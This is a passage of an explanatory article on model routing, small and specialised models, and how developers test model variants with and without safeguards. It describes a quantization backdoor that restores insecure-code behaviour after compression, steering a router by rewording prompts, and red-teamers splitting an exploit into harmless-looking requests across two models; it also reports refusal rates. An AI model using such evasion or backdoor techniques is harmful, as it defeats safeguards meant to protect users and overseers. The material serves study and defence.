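Even cost per correct answer can be misleading. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that gets 20% of requests right at 1 cent each with one that gets 90% right at 10 cents each. The first costs 5 cents per correct answer and the second about 11. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the first produces a net value of 19 cents per request and the second 80 cents. They therefore subtract costs from value instead of dividing one by the other, and they count retries, human review and the expected damage from errors as costs. The paper presents an accounting framework and doesn't include measurements of a working router.

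Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a router in *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) that groups similar requests and sends each group to the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost on it. Choosing among eight models on six benchmarks, the router beat the strongest single model, GPT-5 at medium effort, by 7% in average accuracy. On a cheaper setting, it matched GPT-5 at 27% lower cost. Benchmark questions fall into clearer groups than real requests, so these savings may be hard to reproduce in a product.

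The gains were smaller in Mo, Wen and colleagues' *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which tested safeguard classifiers rather than chat models. The team collected 32,460 conversations and labelled them using 15 categories of harm. Labels from three language models matched in 20,133 cases, and people settled the rest. The team trained five small specialists, each covering one area, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, and a router that sends a conversation to one specialist, several or none.

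The table gives F1 scores for naming the kind of harm. F1 combines the share of real violations a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The unfamiliar conversations came from two collections that the team kept out of training.

| System | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B | 71.84 | 23.08 |
| Single classifier, LlamaGuard3-8B | 70.35 | 46.38 |
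| Specialists with the team's 8B router | 72.21 | 53.00 |
| Same specialists with a nearest-neighbour router | 55.41 | 19.34 |

On familiar material, the routed system led the best single classifier by less than half a point. A simpler router, which chooses by similarity to past examples, scored almost 17 points lower than the better router with the same five specialists. The better router had 8 billion weights, more than all five specialists combined, so the system saves less than the term "small specialists" suggests. With a router of 0.6 billion weights, the system scored 70.58, still slightly ahead of a single classifier of that size.

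### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI made routing familiar to the public in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as what its *Model Release Notes* call a "single auto-switching system". The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a mini version of each that took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The first two signals are imperfect because a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

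William Falcon, head of the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dated back to about 2018, and that outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4 had used a router too.

Users complained at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switcher had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Many people also missed GPT-4o, the model they were used to. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, although Altman still expected most to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

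In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching automatically to the reasoning model for users on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. In its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI said it made the change to maximise choice. Press reports gave a more commercial reason. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but daily use of ChatGPT suffered because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. The two reasons are compatible, and the increased use of an expensive model would have been costly whatever users thought of it.

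Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. During the GPT-5.5 period they could turn it on or off. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* reported that in August 2026 the quick Instant setting could still move up a level by itself. By October that had ended on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer change the level.

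Now the user mostly decides. A subscriber who selects GPT-6 moves a slider from Instant to Extra High, mainly to set how long the model thinks. GPT-6 Sol now answers at every level, and only the Pro setting uses the larger Astra. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 plan to merge its fast and reasoning models into one. Some automation remains. Business customers have a setting that adds thinking automatically, and a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drops to GPT-5.6.

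It can still be hard to tell which model is answering. OpenAI's release notes for 7 October 2026 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, but its help page in early December lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Are smaller models less safe?

There is good reason to expect small models to be less safe, because they have less of the knowledge and judgement needed to tell, for example, a pharmacist's question from a poisoner's. The measured results, however, are mixed.

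Mazeika, Phan and colleagues attacked 33 models and defences with 18 methods in *HarmBench* (2024). Within a family of models, larger models did not resist attacks more reliably than smaller ones. Resistance varied more between families than within them, which suggests that training matters more than size.

Mo and colleagues' results for safeguard classifiers fit that reading. Without extra training, the LlamaGuard3 classifier with 1 billion weights correctly classified conversations as safe or unsafe 45% of the time, and the version with 8 billion did so 70% of the time. But in the ShieldGemma family, the smallest model scored 68% and the largest, with 27 billion weights, scored 52%. After the team trained the two LlamaGuard3 models on its own categories, the smaller scored 87.6% and the larger 88.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model is safer, or that a smaller one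 is.

The effects of compression depend on how far it goes. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and resistance to attack. Quantising to 4 bits largely preserved the original model's behaviour, while quantising to 3 bits did significant damage. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, also did significant damage when it removed half of them. The study used older open models, so the safe number of bits may differ for current ones.

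An attacker can also exploit the rounding. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.035 and 0.045 rounds to 0.04, so many different full-precision models become the same compressed one. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained a model to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code, and worked out how far each weight could move and still round to the same value. They then trained the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. The published model behaved well in tests, but compressing it brought the insecure code back. Anyone who compresses a downloaded model to fit a laptop therefore needs to test the compressed version.

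#### When an attacker can choose the model

A family of models lets an attacker choose which model to ask. The chance that a harmful request succeeds is the chance that the model accepts it times the chance that the model can do it. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Model | Accepts the request | Succeeds if it tries | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 10% | 50% | 5% |
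| Small | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If users can choose between models, the family is as exposed to misuse as its least protected model that is capable enough to help an attacker. Suppose the large model refuses harmful requests reliably, the medium one refuses them less reliably, and the small one never refuses but is too weak to be much help. An attacker will pick the medium model. A router removes the direct choice, but an attacker may still be able to reword a request until it reaches the model they want. With GPT-5, adding "think hard about this" to a prompt was a documented way to influence the routing.

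The cheaper models in current families are capable enough for this to matter. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity and launched both with tighter safeguards. Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, so price does little to keep this level of ability from attackers. Older models widen the choice further, since OpenAI kept the selectable ones when it introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT.

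#### When the router chooses badly

Routers can also make people safer, as fallback does when a classifier blocks a request. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations, such as those with a person in acute distress, to its reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Users objected when the router moved them off GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

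A month later, OpenAI had improved its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and said it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model. It then changed the router to send them to Instant, which answers sooner. The best model for the most delicate conversations had changed within weeks, and a router still tuned to the old models would have kept sending people to a slower one for no benefit.

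The opposite error, classifying a desperate person's message as small talk, is worse because the message never reaches the better-prepared model. Mo and colleagues' design has the same weakness, because a conversation that the router classifies as harmless skips all five specialists and the system labels it safe.

Providers sometimes switch models for reasons unrelated to the request. According to TecAdmin, from 1 December 2026 Google answers requests for the retired Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer model may well be better, but a company that tested its product on Pro is now serving customers with a model from a different size tier.

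### Trusting a small model within limits

Bounded specialisation is a stricter way to use small models. The operator defines what the small model may handle, tests it on those tasks, watches for unfamiliar requests and sends anything outside that scope elsewhere. A shop might use one only for English-language questions about the delivery of existing orders. For a clinical assistant that runs offline in a hospital, Abbas and colleagues recommend that it have a narrow scope, show clearly how old its evidence is, and be ready to decline and call a clinician.

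Letting a small model decline requests is useful because its errors tend to cluster where its confidence is lowest. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong. If it answers only the 800 with the highest confidence, it might get 8 wrong. The other 200 go to a large model, which gets perhaps 8 wrong because they are hard. Total errors fall from 50 to 16, and the large model handles only a fifth of the requests.

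The difficult part is recognising an unfamiliar request. One method converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures its distance from the nearest requests used in testing. Another generates several answers to the same request and checks whether they disagree. Both can miss a request that resembles familiar ones but needs a different answer, such as a delivery question from someone trying to find out where another customer lives.

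Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's failure to detect unsafe conversations. When Mo and colleagues moved their Qwen3Guard-8B classifier to unfamiliar conversations, its accuracy fell only from 89% to 81%, but its F1 score for detecting unsafe ones fell from 91 to 37. Most of the new conversations were probably harmless, so a classifier could miss a large part of the harmful ones and still be right most of the time.

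Limiting what a model can do is more dependable than guessing what it will understand. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a support assistant might draft the explanation of a refund but be unable to issue the refund without a separate check. That limit protects against a customer who tricks the model and a model that oversteps its instructions, even if the detector fails.

Escalation also requires enough capacity to handle the escalated requests. If the small model passes on 200 requests a day and the staff can review only 100, the queue grows until someone changes the threshold so that fewer are escalated. Automated systems can also be overloaded. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its capacity may shorten the context or switch off its verifier to keep up, so the operator has to pay for spare capacity that a calculation based on token prices leaves out.

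## Whether specialised models outperform general ones

With a fixed training budget, a model trained only on finance should learn more finance than one that also has to learn French and cookery, because the budget limits both the number of weights and the number of training tokens. However, a general model can apply skills learned in other fields, and a developer that sells it to millions of customers can pay for a much larger training run. The general model may then outperform the specialised one, even on finance.

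Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, fit both expectations into one picture. They suppose that a model trades accuracy, A, against generality, G, along a curve

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β,

where S is simplicity and α and β set the shape. A lower S means that the developer is coping with more complexity behind the scenes, such as more weights, data and computing power. To take invented numbers, let α be 2 and β be ½, so that A² + G² = (1 − S)². If 1 − S is 0.8, a specialist with a generality of 0.2 has an accuracy of 0.77, and a generalist at 0.6 has only 0.53. If the generalist's makers raise 1 − S to 1, its accuracy rises to 0.8 and it beats the specialist.

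Specialising a model trades performance on some tasks for performance on others, while more computing power and data improve its performance overall. A comparison can therefore isolate the effect of specialisation only if both models are the same age, have equal compute and tools, and are given the same tests. Hardly any published comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Finance, medicine and programming, 2023 to 2025

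The best-known cases involve models that developers have all since replaced several times. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. Just over half of its training text was financial, including news, regulatory filings and pricing data from Bloomberg's own archive. According to Hasan and colleagues, it was more accurate than GPT-3, an older general model, on financial tasks but weaker outside finance.

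GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT in finance too. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On ConvFinQA, a test that requires chains of calculations based on company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. The models were about the same age, since GPT-4 came out two weeks before Bloomberg announced its own. But GPT-4 was far more expensive, so the result shows that scale can outweigh specialisation. It doesn't show how much BloombergGPT gained from training on financial text.

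Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model specialised for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised the general-purpose GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. For each exam question, their program found similar practice questions and showed GPT-4 its own earlier reasoning on them. The program then asked the exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. This method used roughly a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2 needed.

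The comparison between Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. The two came from different companies and different base models, so GPT-4 may have been the better model to start with. The practice questions also came from MedQA itself, so the researchers specialised the prompt instead of the weights.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. Each medical model had been made by training its base model further on biomedical text. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt tuned for the medical version puts its base model at a disadvantage. When the prompts included three worked examples, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and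 tied in the rest.

This is the fairest of the historical tests and the least favourable to specialisation. A likely explanation is that the base models' pretraining had already covered much of the public biomedical literature, so further training on it added little. The tests were mostly exam questions, though, and a medical model might still be better at work that exams don't cover, such as writing clinical notes in a hospital's own format.

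OpenAI made a similar comparison between its own models in competitive programming. It trained its general model o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, a system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers then added a hand-designed strategy, in which the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked them and submitted up to 50 answers per problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human contestants. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

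The later general model o3 scored 396 with the normal 50 submissions and none of the hand-built strategy, as OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). During training, o3 had learned some useful tactics on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one. Both models attempted the same problems, but o3 was newer and OpenAI had spent more compute on its reinforcement learning. o3 also attempted them after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live.

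### GPT-Rosalind in the life sciences

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and drug development, provides better evidence about current models. Its three versions, released between April and October 2026, can be compared with general models from the same period and with a later one.

The April version of GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4, then a current general model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that it outperformed GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, which includes searching the literature and designing laboratory protocols. It improved most at planning the DNA and enzymes needed for cloning experiments.

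OpenAI made the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science material, then gave both models the same three tests, all of which it had designed. This comparison is almost as direct as Jeong's. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026).

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved by Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
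| Genomics and data analysis (GeneBench) | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| Laboratory procedures (LabWorkBench) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

Refusals could account for some of these leads. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained Rosalind, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If the two models were equally good at the questions they attempted, GPT-5.5 would have produced the whole LabWorkBench gap by refusing just 12% of the questions, because its score of 55.8 is about 88% of Rosalind's 63.2. The figure is 9% for medicinal chemistry and 6% for genomics. These were ordinary research tasks, so GPT-5.5 may have refused far fewer.

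Refusals are a weaker explanation for the saving in tokens. They are short, so a model that refuses more should use fewer tokens, but GPT-5.5 used more. On the genomics test, Rosalind needed about 35% fewer tokens per point scored. For a laboratory that runs such analyses daily, this saving may matter more than the extra 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

A customer could also get better answers by spending more on the general model. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation per answer as GPT-5.5, beat Rosalind on OpenAI's tests of virology and of knowledge useful for making biological threats. OpenAI had expected this because it had not trained Rosalind on those subjects. Even within biology, Rosalind's advantage depended on how close the question was to its training material.

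#### The general model catches up

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October, this time without extra training. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. In the terms used for Fable and Mythos, it is a configuration of a general model, sold as a specialised one.

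Even without further training on biology, Astra beat the specially trained Rosalind-5.5 by a wide margin. Astra scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, compared with 28.9% for Rosalind-5.5, 37.7% in genomics, compared with 16.7%, and 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, compared with 44.0%. OpenAI ran the tests itself, with the largest reasoning budget it had tried, and Astra was a generation newer. The result shows that nearly five months of general progress improved performance much more than the training that went into Rosalind-5.5. It doesn't show that further training on biology had stopped working, since OpenAI has not published scores for a version of Astra with that training.

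Comparing Rosalind-6 with Astra also helps to separate skill from willingness to answer. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, with refusals counted as wrong. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model didn't refuse gives about 86% for Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. This correction is rough because each score combines 32 attempts, but the 15-point gap seems to come entirely from refusals, as one would expect from two models with the same weights.

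Medicinal chemistry scores from different months are not directly comparable here. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% on MedChemBench and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. Astra's weights had scored only 49.6% in medicinal chemistry as Rosalind-6, so the questions or the marking must have changed. Sol's score therefore doesn't show that a general model is twice as good as the specialised Rosalind-5.5, which scored 27.5% weeks earlier, in June.

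Comparisons within the newer test are safer. In one problem, the model must assemble a molecule while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, while Sol failed in all ten. One of Sol's answers had a ring of 15 atoms, so any later reasoning about the drug would have been about the wrong molecule. Astra was still weak at choosing compounds and predicting their measured properties, where it earned only about half the credit. A specialised model trained on a drug company's unpublished measurements might do better at those tasks.

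#### Proteins

The strongest specialised models in biology, such as protein models, are not language models. Protein models take in a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or a partial structure, and return a shape or a new sequence. In a related test of DNA design, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of OpenAI's threshold for significant ability, which was to beat Ledidi, a simple and freely available design program, 80% of the time.

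General models have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the company's latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks tested, using only reasoning and ordinary code. A scientist can tell a general model in plain language where a new protein should attach and how many coils it should have, whereas a specialised program may need new software or training to accept a new kind of instruction.

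Two details weaken the claim. Predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness, and some of the best results came from an internal research model that customers can't use. In the laboratory, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, but specialised models had helped supply the sequences and pick the candidates. Those experiments support using the two kinds of model together more than replacing one with the other.

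### Security work

Google's offers to security teams have moved from a specialised model towards a general one. Shao reports that Google previously emphasised Gemini Flash Cyber, a cheap model from its lightweight Flash line, for repeatedly scanning large codebases, and has since begun to offer vetted defenders its general frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cybersecurity guardrails. The offer is part of a programme called Fairwind.

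A cheap model can make up for lower skill by running more times. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw each time it scans a program, while a frontier model has a 50% chance but costs ten times as much per scan. Ten scans by the cheap model then cost the same as one by the frontier model and, if they are independent, have about a 65% chance of finding the flaw. But if the cheap model isn't capable of the reasoning needed to find the flaw, more scans won't help.

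Google's two models suit different jobs, and the move to Argon doesn't show that Flash Cyber performed badly. The models also differ in size, price and safeguards, so even giving both the same test wouldn't isolate the effect of security training. OpenAI's cyber models have closer general-purpose counterparts, but GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some tests and worse on others.

Outside the large companies, researchers have built many specialised systems for penetration testing, in which a team attacks a network with permission to find its weaknesses. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers and classed 11 as frameworks for a particular kind of target or flaw. These frameworks improved efficiency, but mostly on narrow classes of task. Their gains are hard to compare across domains because the papers use different benchmarks. A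 specialised system claimed to be the best in its field may therefore only have done well on a benchmark that few other systems have been tested on.

### Small models for repeated tasks

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools, are another possible use for specialised models. An agent that handles invoices may call a language model thousands of times a day, mostly to extract the same five fields from a document. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models should do most of this work.

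"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes that a company record the calls its agent makes, remove private information, and group the calls by task. The company would then train a small model for each common task and keep a large one for the rest. The researchers estimated that small models could take over about 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on their judgement of what the calls required, and did not build the replacements or measure their errors.

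The case for specialised models is plausible because they can be useful without outperforming a frontier model. If both extract almost every invoice field correctly, the frontier model's greater general intelligence doesn't help, and the company can choose on price and speed. Older kinds of machine learning are already specialised in this way. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a credit-risk model, which often predicts defaults better than people do but isn't expected to do unrelated tasks such as summarising a phone call.

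### How soon general models catch up

| Specialised system | General model that passed it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | None; GPT-4 was already available |
| Med-PaLM 2, May 2023 | GPT-4 with better prompting, November 2023 | Six months |
| o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, announced in December 2024 | Three months |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three months to Astra's release, five to the published scores |

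In these cases a general model overtook the specialised model within about six months. In the medical case the general model had existed all along, but the researchers needed that time to find a good way to prompt it.

Six months is probably too short an estimate of how long specialised models generally stay ahead, because these cases are well known partly because the specialist lost so quickly. Google DeepMind presented its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 in 2020, and OpenAI's general models were still weak at predicting complete structures six years later. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also remains ahead of Astra on most security tasks, although GPT-6 Cyber has been out only since November.

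Developers can also rebuild a specialised model on a newer base model. OpenAI released four cybersecurity models in 2026, which kept them close to its latest general models. Each release required more training and testing, so a company that takes this approach has to keep paying for specialisation.

### When specialisation pays

Whether the cost is worthwhile depends largely on how much a company will use the model before something better replaces it. If n is the number of requests per month, T the number of months the model keeps its advantage, v the benefit per request and C the cost of building and testing it, specialisation pays when

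n × T × v > C.

If a specialised model costs $60,000 to build and saves a fifth of a cent per request, it has to answer 30 million requests to repay that cost. If its advantage lasts six months, the company needs 5 million requests a month, which a large retailer might have but a small clinic would not. For a drug company, the gain per request might be hundreds of dollars, because a slightly better choice of compound can save weeks of laboratory work, so a few hundred requests could be enough.

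A specialised model stays useful longest on narrow tasks that don't change. If it already extracts invoice fields almost perfectly, a more intelligent successor can barely improve on it, so it stays useful until the invoices change or a general model becomes as cheap. Specialised models also stay useful longer on devices that have to work offline or answer within a fraction of a second, where a large model may not be an option however capable it is.

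Private data can also give a specialised model an advantage that lasts as general models improve, provided the data contains something public text lacks. BloombergGPT was trained on a private archive and general models still outperformed it, but on public tests, which couldn't measure much of the archive's value. A company can often get the benefit of its data without training a model, by letting a general model search its documents. Morgan Stanley's tool for summarising client meetings relies on indexed document repositories, according to Hasan and colleagues. Training makes more sense when the useful information is a pattern across thousands of laboratory results, which no search for a single document would find.

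When refusals are the obstacle, the developer should first find out whether they can be removed without training. OpenAI largely managed this with Rosalind-6, but Sol's refusals of advanced security requests barely decreased until the company changed the model's weights. Customers usually can't make either change themselves, so they can either apply for trusted access or use another model.

In Jeong's study, medical models did worse than the general models they were built from three times as often as they did better. This weakens the suggestion by Hasan and colleagues that high-stakes work in a single field favours specialised systems. A hospital choosing between a medical model and the general model it was built from should test both on its own cases, with a good prompt for each.

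## How developers and regulators assess each variant

A developer can test versions of a model that no customer will use, while a hospital comparing two medical models can test only the versions it can buy. Which version the developer tests affects how the result should be interpreted. If a public model fails to write an exploit, it may lack the skill, it may have refused, or a classifier may have blocked the request, and a single score doesn't show which of these happened.

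### Which version to test

To find the most harm a model could help someone do, testers need a version that withholds as little as possible, usually the helpful-only version. Its results indicate how much help an attacker would get by defeating every safeguard or stealing the weights.

Testing the model's own behaviour requires the fully trained model with the outside classifiers switched off, which for Anthropic's top model is Mythos. A helpful-only version lacks some of the training that shaped that behaviour, and in a public release a classifier might be triggered before the model did anything wrong.

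Evaluators should test the public release to learn how well the safeguards work and what an ordinary customer receives. This test covers the whole product, including the classifiers, any fallback model and the system prompt (the written instructions placed before each conversation).

In July 2026, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 to see whether the model could run an online influence campaign. It reported that the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed and that the fully trained model refused the tasks. The first result is more reassuring because it would still hold if someone broke the refusals. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 gave less reassurance, scoring in the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated people.

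The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides the work in much the same way.

| Question | Version Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Can the model help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon? | Largely an earlier helpful-only version |
| Can it match experts at designing biological sequences? | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| How skilled is it at cyberattacks? | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off |
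| Do the cybersecurity classifiers stop attacks? | Fable 5.1 with safeguards on |
| Does the model itself decline harmful requests? | The shared model without classifiers, with and without a system prompt |
| Does it misbehave on its own initiative? | Mythos 5.1 |

### Biology tests on a helpful-only version

Refusals lowered the scores in several of Anthropic's biology tests, so the company took some results from a helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

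Tests of a helpful-only version can still underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic's helpful-only model refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks. Expert testers also found that it guessed at doses and overstated what a design could achieve, and Anthropic suspects that such faults may be worse in this version than in the finished model. Removing safety training may therefore make a model less careful as well as more willing to help, so a low score doesn't rule out that the finished model would do better if its refusals were bypassed.

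The card is also inconsistent about which version produced the results. It first says that every evaluation in the risk section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but later says that several scores came from the earlier version. Anthropic calls the earlier version representative, so the difference may be small, but readers cannot check this.

Even after evaluators choose the right version to test, it can still be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the next model also stayed below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace rare experts, but he wants to know what score would have put it above that level.

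### Cybersecurity tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic measured hacking ability only on Mythos 5.1. Starting from known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. On ExploitBench, it gained complete control in 222 of 410 runs.

The card gives no such scores for Fable. Fable's classifiers fired consistently throughout these tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This follows for open requests for an exploit, like those in the tests, but a real attacker can disguise the aim. The conclusion therefore depends on two further sets of tests, one of coverage and one of robustness.

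Coverage tests measure whether the classifiers detect the subjects they are meant to block. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored the maximum on Anthropic's harmful examples, so this test can no longer show improvement. To check whether safeguards also block legitimate work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of these each tested model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

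The company also tested whether the classifiers correctly allow searches for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, and block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has.

Robustness tests add an attacker. In Anthropic's automated version, the attacker is a helpful-only model that can call Fable up to 400 times. It is notified when a request is blocked and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Its tasks include encrypting a victim's files for ransom and copying itself to other machines, and a program checks whether each attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5.

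Outside testers also looked for weaknesses. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to request 100 harmful and 100 dual-use pieces of information and got useful answers to only two requests, both dual-use. Staff at another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing and sent more than 6,500 requests. They never got a working exploit from Fable alone, but in 10 sessions they split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Fable answered these requests, which didn't reveal the target or the overall aim. In four of those sessions, the testers completed an exploit with the help of a less capable model.

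Anthropic replies that the weaker model supplied the critical steps in every case and that less capable models could probably have produced the same material unaided. Giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable would show whether this is true. Either way, testing each model separately can miss attacks that combine two models.

### The same names for different set-ups

The card's section on harmful requests uses the two names differently. Anthropic ran all the tests in this section without the production classifiers. Where it distinguishes the two, "Mythos 5.1" means the model reached through the developer API with no system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" means the same model on the claude.ai website with a nearly final system prompt.

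| Set-up | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| claude.ai system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The claude.ai system prompt cut the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47% and added only a few mistaken refusals. A company that builds its own product on Fable writes its own system prompt, so the lower rate may not apply to it. The biology and cybersecurity classifiers might not make up the difference, because most of Fable's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In those answers, Fable might refuse to name a dose and then explain how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many discouraged drug use.

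Anthropic itself mixed up the names in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days after publication it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

### Misaligned behaviour and fallback

For the version 5 generation, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because both use the same underlying model. The inference is sound when that model is answering, but after a classifier blocks a request, a Fable user may get answers from Opus 4.8, which has its own weights and tendencies.

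The behavioural audit of the 5.1 models therefore includes a separate assessment of how fallback affects behaviour. Averaging the two models' results would be a poor substitute, because the older model takes over a conversation it did not begin, perhaps with a task half finished, and may accept whatever the first model wrote about what the user had authorised. The handover happens automatically in most Claude applications, but Anthropic requires API customers to configure it themselves, so a test on claude.ai doesn't cover their setups.

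Some evidence about how a model behaves comes only from using it. Anthropic monitors its staff's work with each model, and it considered the evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less when it was assessed. New versions arrive every two or three months, so a variant may have a successor before its use has produced much evidence.

### Why one set of results misleads

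In 2025 the safety research organisation FAR.AI argued that companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model tested with safeguards can look safe either because it refuses dangerous requests or because it isn't capable enough to help with them. A jailbreak could expose the abilities of a model that merely refuses, while safeguards on a weak model remain unproven and may fail in a more capable successor. Tests without safeguards measure the danger but not how well the public is protected from it.

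The researchers demonstrated this on four models that are long out of date. They first measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might send.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
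| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
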